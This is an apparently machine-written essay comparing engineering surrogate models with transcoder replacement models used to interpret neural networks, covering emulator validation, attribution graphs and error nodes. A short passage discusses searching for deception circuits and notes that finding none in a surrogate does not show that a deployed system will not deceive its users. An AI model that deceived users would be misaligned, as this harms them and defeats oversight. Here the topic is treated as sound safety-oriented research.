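# Surrogate models in science and engineering, and what they teach about inferring from a replacement model to a neural network

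## Surrogates, targets and the replacement model of a neural network

A surrogate model is a model that people study or run in place of another system, called the target, because the target is too slow, too expensive or too hard to understand directly. Engineers and scientists have used surrogates for decades, since a team designing a reactor or projecting the climate cannot run its full simulation for every case it cares about. More recently, the practice has spread to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers there build a more readable surrogate for part of a network, study it, and draw conclusions about the network. Those conclusions are justified only to the extent that there are good reasons to think findings about the surrogate also apply to the network.

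Most of the older experience comes from emulators, reduced-order models and local surrogates.

An emulator is a fast statistical model fitted to runs of a simulator, a computer program that calculates how some physical system behaves. mogp-emulator's *Definition of Term*, a page of documentation for emulation software, gives the example of a nuclear reactor. The simulator takes the flow of gas through the reactor and computes the steady mean temperature of the core. The emulator predicts what temperature the simulator would compute, and attaches probabilities to the prediction. O'Hagan (2004), in *Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs*, notes that a thorough study of how outputs depend on inputs may need millions of runs, and that one million runs of a one-second simulator take 11.5 days. With an emulator, a few hundred runs can often replace hundreds of thousands. O'Hagan says the emulator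 should return the known output with no uncertainty at any input where someone has already run the simulator, and give a plausible value with a realistic spread around it everywhere else.

A reduced-order model is a smaller system of equations derived from the target's own. A simulation of heat spreading through an engine part might track the temperature at a million points, using a million coupled equations. But the temperatures do not vary independently, and most states that occur in practice are close to a mixture of a few dozen basic patterns. The engineer therefore writes the full state as $x \approx Vq$, where the columns of $V$ are the patterns (at right angles to one another and of unit length) and $q$ is a short list of weights. If the large system is $dx/dt = Ax$, the small one is $dq/dt = V^{\top}AV\,q$, a few dozen equations that a laptop can solve quickly. The small model cannot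 represent any part of the true state that lies outside these patterns.

A local surrogate is a simple model, often a weighted sum of a few input variables, fitted to a black box's behaviour around one input. The best-known method for making one is LIME, published in 2016. If a bank's classifier rejects an applicant, a local surrogate might show that income and length of employment mattered most for similar applicants. People use the surrogate to understand the classifier rather than to save computing time, since the classifier was already quick.

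The replacement model of a neural network is also meant to be read. An engineer with an emulator has to limit checks against the simulator, because each one requires a slow run. An interpretability researcher can run the original network as often as needed, but building the surrogate takes a lot of computation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) estimate that building one for Gemma 2 9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, would take about 3,844 hours on a high-end GPU. Researchers can therefore check the surrogate's outputs easily, but it is harder to find out whether its readable description of the network's inner workings is correct.

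### What the surrogate replaces

Large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps, for each token, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer of the network adds something to that list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as two additions:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

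Here $h$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer. Attention moves information from one token's position to another's. The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, then works on each position separately. In its basic form it multiplies the list by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to every resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

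The numbers in the middle, after $\sigma$, are the neurons. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the original token information plus the sum of what the attention and MLP layers have added so far. We can therefore ask how much each component contributed.

The MLP layers are where this accounting gets stuck. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts, and anything a researcher would recognise as a concept tends to involve a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this by training a substitute for the layer, a transcoder. It has the same general shape as an MLP but is much wider, and for any given token only a few of its units are active. These units are its features. With $x$ as the input to the MLP layer, the transcoder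 computes

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector, which the transcoder scales by that activation and adds to the output. The original network stays fixed while the transcoder trains, on up to billions of tokens according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), to minimise

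$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert z(x)\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the layer's true output and the transcoder's. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the features and so pushes most of them to zero. The number $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Researchers thus deliberately accept some inaccuracy to get a list of active features short enough to read. The formula includes the layer's output but not the MLP's own matrices or neurons, so training pushes the transcoder to match the output without requiring it to compute that output the way the MLP does.

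The replacement model makes connections between features simple. If one feature feeds a later one directly through the residual stream, its contribution is its activation, which depends on the text, multiplied by a fixed number, the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. Dunefsky and colleagues used a similar calculation to see which tokens most directly activate one feature of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The top tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so the researchers interpreted the feature as one for Polish surnames, without needing any example texts.

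Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, use a more elaborate version. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and of every later one. If $a^{\ell}$ stands for the feature activations at layer $\ell$, the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output $y^{\ell}$ is a sum over all layers up to it:

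$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU passes a number through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise gives zero. All the layers train together, on the loss

$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert \hat{y}^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}\rVert\,a^{\ell}_i\right)$$

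The constant $c$ sets how sharply the penalty rises. Since tanh levels off, a very active feature is penalized only slightly more than a moderately active one, so the penalty is closer to a count of active features than to a sum of their activations. An ordinary transcoder is the special case in which no feature contributes beyond its own layer, as *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) notes.

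The cross-layer design shortens explanations. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of features that all stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version replaced that chain with features at the first layer. The result is easier to read, but its causal structure differs from the network's. If the network does build up its Copenhagen signal over several layers, the surrogate omits that process, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge.

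### The replacement model and its local version

The replacement model swaps every MLP layer for its transcoder reconstruction, while attention works as before. Errors build up from layer to layer because each transcoder was trained on inputs from the original network but now receives inputs that earlier transcoders have slightly distorted. The effect on the final output varies considerably. With the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer research model, the most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a deliberately non-trivial set of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a match on 98.7% of tokens for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, though on different material. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports swapping all 32 targeted MLPs in an image generator, FLUX.1 schnell. The pictures kept their composition and style but differed in textures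 and small objects.

A model that reproduces the original's answer only some of the time is an awkward basis for explaining a particular answer. So for each prompt they want to study, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original network on the prompt and record what happens inside it. Then they make three changes to the replacement model:

- They freeze the attention patterns, meaning the weights that determine how much information moves from each token to each other one, at the values the original network used.
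- They freeze the normalisation factors, by which a transformer rescales its residual stream before each step.
- At every layer and token position they add an error term, $e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$, equal to whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce there.

The result matches the original exactly on that prompt, in its internal activations as well as its output, but the error terms guarantee this however poor the transcoders are. Both models start from the same tokens, so the first transcoder receives the same input as the first MLP and returns $\hat{y}^{1}$. The error term then adds $y^{1} - \hat{y}^{1}$, which gives $y^{1}$, the true output. With attention and normalisation frozen, the next layer also receives the same input as in the original, and the same cancellation happens at every layer. Transcoders with random weights would produce the same exact match, and so would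 transcoders that always returned zero, in which case the error terms would contain the entire output of every MLP layer.

The exact match therefore holds by construction and is not evidence of accuracy. By O'Hagan's first requirement, an emulator also matches its simulator exactly at the inputs used to fit it, and nobody treats that match as a success. O'Hagan tests an emulator by running the simulator at new inputs and checking whether the results fall where the emulator predicted. Ameisen and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only "zero-size perturbations". They compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but may differ from it everywhere else.

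How much the error terms contribute depends on the quality of the transcoder, and an attribution graph shows their contribution. Ameisen and colleagues compute this graph from the local replacement model to show how the prompt led to one output token. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the candidate outputs and the error terms. The weight of an arrow is the activation of the feature it starts from multiplied by the strength of the connection. Freezing has made everything between features linear, so the weights of the arrows entering a feature add up exactly to its total input.

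Each error term appears in this diagram as an error node, which has outgoing arrows but no incoming ones. It affects later features, but nothing in the graph accounts for it. Error nodes matter little on some prompts but make up nearly the whole graph on others. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, a request in scrambled spelling for password-stealing software, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace where the refusal came from, even though the local replacement model matched the network perfectly on that prompt.

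### Four claims about one acronym

In the main worked example in *Circuit Tracing*, an 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the network cannot have memorised its acronym. In the simplified graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote that word's first letter in the right position, and these lead to features that promote "DAG". Features for being inside an acronym and for an N at its start also contribute.

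A reader of this graph might draw any of several conclusions about the network. The weakest is that the network outputs "DAG" on this prompt. That is true, but one run of the network is enough to establish it. The graph adds no evidence, because the local replacement model would have produced the same output whatever it contained.

A stronger belief is that the network generally completes unfamiliar names with their initials, on other prompts as well. The same model completes "The International Advanced Security Group (IA" with "SG", which is some evidence for this, but it comes from running the network again. The local replacement model for the first prompt includes that prompt's attention patterns and error terms, which don't apply to the second. A claim about a range of prompts needs evidence from across that range, either from the network itself or from a surrogate tested across it.

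An even stronger claim is about what would happen if an internal state were different. From the graph, one would predict that weakening the "Digital" features would weaken the features that promote a D, and with them "DAG". Ordinary runs cannot confirm this, because nobody changes the internal state in them. Testing it requires changing the corresponding state inside the original network. Ameisen and colleagues made this change in the "DAG" example, and the effects were broadly in the predicted direction.

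The strongest claim, and the one most readers will take from the diagram, is that the network actually goes through these steps. This could be false even if all the weaker claims were true, because two systems can respond alike to every disturbance anyone has tried and still work differently. The network might strengthen each letter gradually over many layers where the cross-layer transcoder shows a single step. In this example, part of the real process probably also lies outside the graph. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns, which the method freezes and does not try to explain.

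Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give a general reason for keeping such claims apart. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which has three rungs, from lowest to highest: whether two things occur together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether a change would have made the difference in a particular case. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on a higher one. In their example, a researcher alters some activations and finds that a model now refuses requests it used to accept. This shows that the alteration changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, because other accounts of the network may fit the same result. The same limit applies to the acronym's "actual steps", because an experiment can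 rule out only those rival accounts that predict a different outcome.

### A chain of inferences

People usually have to reason through more than one model to get from a surrogate to the thing they care about. Those who work with emulators have long had to deal with this, because their target, the simulator, is itself a model of something else. They have to infer from the emulator to the simulator, and then from the simulator to the world.

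O'Hagan distinguishes code uncertainty, which is doubt about what the simulator would have computed, from model discrepancy, which is the gap between the simulator's output and reality. Enough extra runs will shrink code uncertainty to almost nothing, but they won't reduce model discrepancy. Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, treat the discrepancy as what remains even when the simulator's settings fit the observations as well as they can, and they estimate it from measurements of the real system. Bastos (2010) develops checks for both the emulator and the model of the discrepancy. In climate science, Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?*, note that an emulator reproducing a climate model also reproduces its biases.

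Checking only the final prediction against reality, and not the intermediate steps, can be misleading, as *Discrepancy Modeling with Intermediate Variables* (2026) shows. The paper studies a simulator of the atomic nucleus whose underlying equation is only approximate, so its accuracy cannot improve past some unknown point. Fitting the emulator and a correction for the discrepancy at the same time is a promising remedy, but it can become impossible to separate their effects. The final prediction may then agree well with reality even though one of them is wrong, because the other has compensated for the error.

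For a neural network, we infer from the graph to the replacement model, from the replacement model to the network, and from the network to the behaviour of a deployed system.

The first of these steps can introduce errors, even though the graph is computed directly from the local replacement model, because people read a trimmed and labelled version of it. For the "SG" prompt, the default trimming leaves 55 nodes, and the graph scores 0.70 on a measure of how much of the important nodes' input it accounts for. Keeping 236 nodes raises the score to 0.87. The labels are human judgements and can be wrong. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought that a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually responds to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. Such an error would make an explanation wrong even if the replacement model copied the network perfectly.

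The error nodes, the frozen attention and the possibility of a different mechanism all limit what a replacement model can show about the network, so inferences from one to the other need support from experiments on the network itself. The last step, from the network to the deployed system, resembles the step from a simulator to the world, but the gap has a different source because the network is a component of the deployed system rather than an approximation of it. In use, the network may receive long conversations, hidden instructions from the company that runs it and material from other software, which may not resemble the short prompts in an interpretability study. Joshi and colleagues cite a case in which disabling a circuit suppressed a behaviour on the test prompts, but the circuit proved brittle when the inputs changed.

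Safety claims tend to require every inference to hold, including those from the replacement model to the network and from the network to the deployed system. Barez and colleagues consider a researcher who searches a replacement model for circuits that produce deception and finds none. This result is about the replacement model. To conclude that the network contains no such circuit, the researcher would need grounds for thinking that the transcoders would have captured one, and that its parts were not in the error nodes or the attention patterns. To conclude that the deployed system will not deceive its users, the researcher would also need evidence about the conditions of use, which further work on the graph cannot provide.

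## Checking a surrogate against the original at new inputs

The most basic evidence for a surrogate is that it predicts what the target does at inputs not used to build it. Emulator builders have developed this check furthest, partly because their surrogates give a range as well as a best guess. They can check how close a prediction is to the target's output and whether the error is about as large as the range implies. A replacement model of a neural network gives no such range, so researchers can measure its errors but have no predicted size to compare them with.

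### How a Gaussian process emulator makes predictions

The standard emulator is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs jointly follow a normal distribution. The simulator usually gives the same output whenever it is run on the same input, so the probabilities describe the modeller's uncertainty about runs that nobody has done.

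Before looking at any runs, the modeller chooses a trend $h(x)^{\top}\beta$, for instance a straight line in each input, and a rule for how closely the outputs at two inputs should resemble each other. Bastos and O'Hagan (2009), in *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators*, use the rule

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\eta(x),\eta(x')] = \sigma^2\,C(x,x'), \qquad C(x,x') = \exp\Big\{-\sum_k \Big(\frac{x_k-x'_k}{\psi_k}\Big)^2\Big\}$$

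Here $\eta(x)$ is the simulator's output at input $x$, and $\sigma^2$ sets how far outputs tend to deviate from the trend. Each $\psi_k$ is a correlation length, which sets how far one can move along input $k$ before the output is only weakly correlated with the output at the starting point.

The modeller then runs the simulator at $n$ training inputs and collects the outputs in a list $y$. Let $H$ hold the trend terms at those inputs, $A$ the correlations between each pair of them, and $t(x)$ the correlations between a new input $x$ and each of them. The emulator's predictive mean and variance at $x$ are

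$$m(x) = h(x)^{\top}\hat\beta + t(x)^{\top}A^{-1}(y - H\hat\beta)$$

$$v(x) = \hat\sigma^2\Big[1 - t(x)^{\top}A^{-1}t(x) + r(x)^{\top}(H^{\top}A^{-1}H)^{-1}r(x)\Big], \qquad r(x) = h(x) - H^{\top}A^{-1}t(x)$$

The mean is the fitted trend plus a correction that depends mostly on how far nearby training runs departed from that trend. The variance starts at $\hat\sigma^2$ and falls further when nearby runs are more informative. The last term adds a little back because the trend is itself an estimate.

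For example, suppose the trend is known to be zero, $\sigma$ and $\psi$ are both 1, and the only training run, at $x=0$, gave an output of 2. At $x=0.5$ the correlation with that run is $e^{-0.25}\approx 0.78$, so the emulator predicts 1.56 with a standard deviation of 0.63. At $x=2$ the correlation is only 0.02, so the prediction falls almost to zero and the standard deviation rises almost to 1.

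At a training input $x_i$, the list $t(x_i)$ is the $i$-th column of $A$, so $A^{-1}t(x_i)$ has a 1 in the $i$-th place and zeros elsewhere. The formulas then give $m(x_i)=y_i$ and $v(x_i)=0$. This holds for any simulator and any correlation lengths, however badly chosen. With $\psi=1000$, the one-run emulator would still return exactly 2 at $x=0$, but would also predict almost exactly 2 at $x=2$, with a standard deviation of about 0.003. A perfect match at the training runs is therefore no more informative than a local replacement model's match on its own prompt.

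### What errors at fresh inputs reveal

Bastos and O'Hagan test an emulator on a second set of simulator runs, the validation runs. These should cover the whole region in which people will use the emulator, since otherwise it could pass despite predicting poorly in an untested part. Holding back some of the training runs is a poorer option because, as mogp-emulator's *Procedure* explains, modellers usually spread training inputs evenly through the space, and a subset of such a design seldom makes a good test. The documentation recommends choosing validation inputs after building the emulator, taking into account the training inputs' locations and the emulator's correlation lengths.

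The simplest diagnostic is the standardised error, the miss at a validation input $x^*_i$ divided by the standard deviation that the emulator predicted there:

$$e_i = \frac{\eta(x^*_i) - m(x^*_i)}{\sqrt{v(x^*_i)}}$$

If the emulator is valid, these errors approximately follow a standard normal distribution, so about one in twenty will be larger than 2 in either direction. A few such errors among a hundred runs are nothing to worry about. Patterns among them are more informative, because different faults in the emulator tend to produce different patterns:

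| Pattern in the standardised errors | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| One very large error | The simulator behaves irregularly near that input, which a few more runs there can confirm |
| Large errors of the same sign in one region | The trend is wrong or badly estimated |
| Large errors close to training inputs | The correlation lengths are too long, so nearby runs influence predictions too strongly |
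| Unusually small errors close to training inputs | The correlation lengths are too short |
| Large errors with no clear pattern | The estimate of $\sigma^2$ is too small |
| Errors much more variable in one region than another | The simulator's output changes faster in some places than others, but the emulator assumes the same smoothness everywhere |

Bastos and O'Hagan advise caution in reading these patterns, since all the parts of an emulator interact in producing them.

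A second check is interval coverage, the share of validation outputs that fall inside the 95% intervals the emulator gives for them. If only 80% fall inside, the intervals are too narrow, and if all of several hundred do, they are probably too wide.

### Errors that pass separately and fail together

Both of these checks use one validation run at a time, but an emulator also predicts how its errors at different inputs will be related. If its prediction is too low at one input, it is probably too low at a very similar one.

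Suppose two validation inputs are so close that the emulator gives their errors a correlation of 0.9. The simulator's output is 1.5 predictive standard deviations above the prediction at one input and 1.5 below it at the other. Each error is acceptable on its own, since a valid emulator would miss by at least that much about 13% of the time. But the difference between the two errors should have a variance of $1+1-2(0.9)=0.2$, or a standard deviation of about 0.45. The actual difference is 3, which is 6.7 of these smaller standard deviations.

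The squared Mahalanobis distance takes these correlations into account. With $y^*$ as the validation outputs, $m^*$ as the predictions and $V^*$ as the predicted covariances of the errors, it is

$$M = (y^*-m^*)^{\top}(V^*)^{-1}(y^*-m^*)$$

Its expected value for a valid emulator is the number of validation runs. For the two errors above,

$$M = \frac{1.5^2 + 1.5^2 + 2(0.9)(1.5)(1.5)}{1-0.9^2} = \frac{8.55}{0.19} = 45$$

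where about 2 is expected. If both errors had been $+1.5$, the result would have been an unremarkable 2.4.

The simulator's output changes far more between the two inputs than the emulator allowed for. This might not matter to someone who only wants a rough value at each input, but the emulator would seriously mislead someone who wants the effect of a small change in the input, because that effect is the difference between two predictions.

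The same thing happened when Bastos and O'Hagan built an emulator of an artificial function of two inputs from 20 runs and tested it on 25 new runs. Of the 25 outputs, 23 fell inside their 95% intervals. The squares of the standardised errors added up to 24.4, close to the 25 expected if the errors were independent. But the squared Mahalanobis distance was 70.4, when its expected value was 25 with a standard deviation of 12.4.

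To find the fault, the researchers ordered the validation runs, starting with the most uncertain, and removed from each error the part that earlier errors predicted. Two large values appeared near the end, which suggested that the correlation lengths were too long. Both came from runs in which the first input was below 0.2, where the function changes steeply. They added the 25 validation runs and five others to the training set and refitted the emulator. The correlation length for the first input fell from 0.24 to 0.18. On 30 new runs, the squared distance was 51.1 against an expected 30, so the emulator was much better but still somewhat overconfident.

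Runs added to the training set can no longer test the emulator, so each rebuild requires new validation runs. Bastos and O'Hagan stopped after the second round, put all the runs into a final emulator and judged that it did not need retesting, although in this case they could plot the true function and see that the emulator matched it well. The mogp-emulator documentation recommends fresh validation data after every rebuild and warns that even an emulator with no failures may cause problems later.

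An emulator can also fail these tests and still be useful, because they check whether its stated uncertainty is right rather than whether its predictions are close. With a very large training set, the predicted standard deviations become tiny, so errors too small to matter in practice can be large relative to them. Bastos and O'Hagan accept that such an emulator may be good enough, depending on its use.

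### Stated uncertainty in recent emulators

Many recent emulators are neural networks that predict a whole physical field, such as the flow of a fluid across a grid. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two common designs give reliable uncertainties. One is an ensemble, which runs the same network several times with different random noise, and the spread of the results gives the uncertainty. The other is a generative model that works on a compressed version of the grid and turns random noise into possible forecasts. Both designs had roughly the same number of parameters and the same limit on training time.

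They asked how often the true value fell inside intervals with stated coverage from 5% to 95%, and averaged the gap between stated and actual coverage. When the emulators predicted the next few time steps from a true starting state, the average gaps were:

| Simulated system | Ensemble | Generative model |
|---|---|---|
| Advection–diffusion, a simple flow that gradually smooths out | 0.04 | 0.02 |
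| Gray–Scott, chemical reactions that form spots and spirals | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Navier–Stokes, a fluid driven by buoyancy | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Gross–Pitaevskii, a quantum fluid stirred by a laser | 0.04 | 0.24 |

A gap of 0.28 means that actual coverage differed from stated coverage by 28 percentage points on average. Where the gaps were large, the intervals were generally too narrow. The generative model's typical error on the Navier–Stokes system was nevertheless below 1% of the field's natural variation. In some ensemble runs, coverage got worse while the ordinary validation loss was still improving. Low error is therefore weak evidence that an emulator's stated uncertainty is right.

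Calibration, the match between stated and actual coverage, usually worsened further when the emulators ran for 100 steps on their own output. Greenbury and colleagues could improve it afterwards with conformal prediction, which uses errors on a separate set of runs to adjust the width of the intervals. The adjustment can be relied on only for runs similar to those in that set. The study's coverage measure counts each grid point separately, so it would miss the kind of fault that the Mahalanobis distance exposed in the two-input example.

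Some emulators do much better. In *A statistical framework for quantitative spectroscopy of luminous blue stars*, Urbaneja (2026) built a Gaussian process emulator from 995 runs of a program that computes the spectra of hot stars from 11 parameters, such as temperature and surface gravity. The emulator reproduced the program's output within the emulator's stated uncertainties. When Urbaneja used it to infer the parameters of stars, the intervals were if anything slightly too wide. The methods and tests differ too much from those of Greenbury and colleagues for a direct comparison, but a smoothly varying spectrum is probably easier to emulate than a turbulent fluid. Urbaneja claims accuracy only within the range of parameters covered by the training runs.

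### Reconstructing each layer and replacing them all

An emulator that runs on its own output takes in its own earlier errors. Similarly, each transcoder after the first in a replacement model receives input that earlier transcoders have distorted. There are therefore two ways to measure a replacement model's accuracy, which Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, call reconstruction and replacement. Reconstruction gives each transcoder the true input to its layer and compares its output with the MLP's. Replacement swaps all the MLPs for transcoders at once and compares the resulting model's final predictions with the original's.

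The usual measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert y - \hat y\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert y - \bar y\rVert^2}$$

where $y$ is the MLP's output, $\hat y$ the transcoder's and $\bar y$ the average output. It is 0 for a perfect transcoder and 1 for one that does no better than always giving the average.

For replacement, researchers often report top-token agreement, the share of prompts on which both models consider the same next token most likely. They may also report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares all the probabilities:

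$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that the original and the replacement give to token $i$. A replacement can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the original gives two tokens 51% and 49%, and the replacement gives them 49% and 51%, the top token changes but the divergence is only 0.0008. If the original gives the first token 99% and the replacement gives it 60%, the top token is the same but the divergence is 0.46.

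A transcoder with low reconstruction error can still be a poor replacement for the original model. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained on their 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 active features per token, but it matched the original's top token on only half of their test prompts. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reconstruction error was higher, at 21.7%, even with 235 active features per token.

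One reason for the difference is that errors accumulate. The 18-layer model has 17 MLP layers. If each replaced layer shifted the final output by the same small amount in an unrelated direction, the total error would be about four times that of one layer, since $\sqrt{17}\approx 4.1$. If all the shifts were in the same direction, the total would be 17 times the error of one layer. The average reconstruction error could be the same in both cases, just as emulator errors that are acceptable individually can be unacceptable together. The real process is more complicated, because a distorted input also changes the errors that later transcoders make.

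Another reason is that variance is a poor guide to what matters for the model's prediction. Suppose an MLP's output has two independent parts, with variances of 9 and 1, and only the second part affects the next token. A transcoder that captures only the first part explains 90% of the variance but loses everything relevant to the prediction, while one that captures only the second part explains 10% and preserves the prediction.

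Shabalin and Piotrowski found a case in which the two measures favour different surrogates. As an alternative to transcoders, they kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer, typically 32 to 128, and trained a linear correction to the layer's output. These trimmed layers left more variance unexplained than transcoders did, but produced a lower KL divergence when they replaced every layer at once. Further correction terms improved reconstruction but not the divergence. The researchers conclude that some of what transcoders learn is irrelevant to the network's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because training the correction directly penalised KL divergence, while standard transcoder training rewards only reconstruction and sparsity.

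*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and 70–80% of variance explained for cross-layer transcoders trained on two small open models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The replacement score is calculated from the attribution graph. It measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced through features back to the input tokens, with the rest starting at error nodes, so Shabalin and Piotrowski class it as a measure of reconstruction. The name can cause confusion, because a score of 0.8 does not mean that the replacement model gives the same answer as the original 80% of the time. Draye and colleagues also tried training transcoders to improve the score directly, but the results were unstable, so they still use reconstruction error as a proxy.

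### Why agreement ranges from 50% to 98.7%

Ameisen and colleagues report 50% agreement, much lower than the 98.7% in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, but the two studies used very different prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues sampled text similar to language models' training data. They kept only cases where the original model predicted the next token correctly but gave it a probability below 80%. This removed easy tokens, such as the second half of a common phrase, which almost any surrogate would predict correctly.

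When only two tokens are plausible, a probability of $p$ for the first corresponds to a gap of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ between the network's scores for them. The gap is 0.2 at 55%, 1.4 at 80% and 4.6 at 99%. If errors in the replacement model shift the gap by 1 towards the second token, the answer changes at 55% but not at 80% or 99%. By excluding confident predictions, this filter therefore increases the share of prompts on which a small error can change the answer.

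The memory study used prompts from a system that stores facts about a user. In each prompt, the network must extract a fact from a conversation, decide what to do with a stored memory, or answer a question from stored memories. The prompt ends partway through a fixed piece of formatting, so the next token begins the answer. Decisions about a stored memory have only four allowed answers: add, update, delete or none. The researchers tested 50 prompts of each type on four sizes of Qwen-3, an open family of models. Agreement was 98.7% (148 of 150 prompts) for the 0.6- and 14-billion-parameter versions and 97.3% (146 of 150) for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions. The average KL divergence was between 0.0004 and 0.0026.

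A single surrogate could show very different rates of agreement with the network, depending on the prompts used to test it. Suppose it agrees with the network on 50% of hard prompts and 99% of easy ones, and that one in five ordinary prompts is hard. A test on ordinary prompts would show about 89% agreement, while a test on only the hard ones would show 50%.

The networks and transcoders also differed. Size alone does not seem to explain the gap, since the smallest and largest Qwen models had the same agreement. The type of transcoder probably doesn't explain it either, since the memory study used ordinary transcoders, and Ameisen and colleagues found that these agreed with the original less often than cross-layer ones did. The network's design can matter, however. Shabalin and Piotrowski found higher KL divergences for Gemma 3 than for Llama and Qwen models with similarly sparse transcoders,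 and linked this to an extra normalisation step after each of Gemma's MLP layers. The two studies share neither a network nor a set of prompts, so their results don't show how much of the gap each difference explains.

Another uncertainty about the higher figure is whether the researchers removed the error terms before measuring agreement, which the memory study's appendix on fidelity does not make clear. If they did not, we could learn almost nothing about the transcoders from the figures.

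Even taken at face value, the 98.7% agreement supports a narrower conclusion than the study draws. In the smallest Qwen model, the researchers found no features with a detectable effect on extracting facts or answering questions. They argue that the high agreement rules out poor transcoders as the explanation. It does suggest that the transcoders together preserve the information needed for the answer. But the main test removed only ten features at a time, so it could miss a computation spread thinly across many features. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the measured effect on extracting facts rose from 0.22 to 0.36 when the researchers removed 100 features instead of ten.

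Judging a replacement model requires measuring its agreement with the original network on prompts like those the conclusion is about. Bastos and O'Hagan likewise require validation runs to cover the region where the surrogate will be used. Agreement on memory prompts is little help in deciding whether to trust an explanation of how a network handles a medical question or refuses a dangerous request.

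### No predicted error at a new prompt

Replacement models have no equivalent of the emulator's variance $v(x)$, which researchers can calculate before running the simulator at $x$. A transcoder outputs a single list of numbers with no range around it. Researchers can measure its error, but they cannot compute a standardised error or check interval coverage, because both require a prediction of how large the error should be.

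Each error node records the error that researchers measured on the chosen prompt, so it does not estimate the error on another prompt. To find that error, they would have to run the original network again.

Testing a sample of prompts allows a limited prediction. If the 150 memory prompts were a random sample of all such prompts, 148 matches would imply a true agreement rate between about 95% and 99.6%, with 95% confidence. But this rate is an average over all such prompts and doesn't show which ones are likely to produce a mismatch. An emulator's variance changes from one input to the next, so a user can see which predictions are less certain.

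This hardly matters for a single known prompt, because running the original network takes little compute and shows the error directly. It matters more when a conclusion covers prompts nobody has written or internal changes nobody has tried.

Researchers could try to build the missing part by training a second model to predict the size of a transcoder's error from the features active on a prompt. They would then need to check on new prompts that the actual errors fall within the predicted ranges as often as they should. Greenbury and colleagues' results suggest that this check would be essential, because a model can be accurate on average and still badly underestimate its own errors. A good test case would be the scrambled request for password-stealing software, where almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. A useful error estimate would have been high for that prompt before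 anyone drew the graph. The estimate would still be statistical, though, and a guaranteed limit on the error would have to come from a calculation.

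## Bounding a surrogate's error by calculation

For some reduced-order models, engineers can calculate an upper limit on the surrogate's error at a new input without solving the full problem there. They put the surrogate's answer into the target's equations, measure how far it is from satisfying them, and convert that measurement into the limit. The limit follows from the equations by a short proof, whereas an emulator's variance depends on assumptions about how the simulator behaves between runs, which new runs may contradict.

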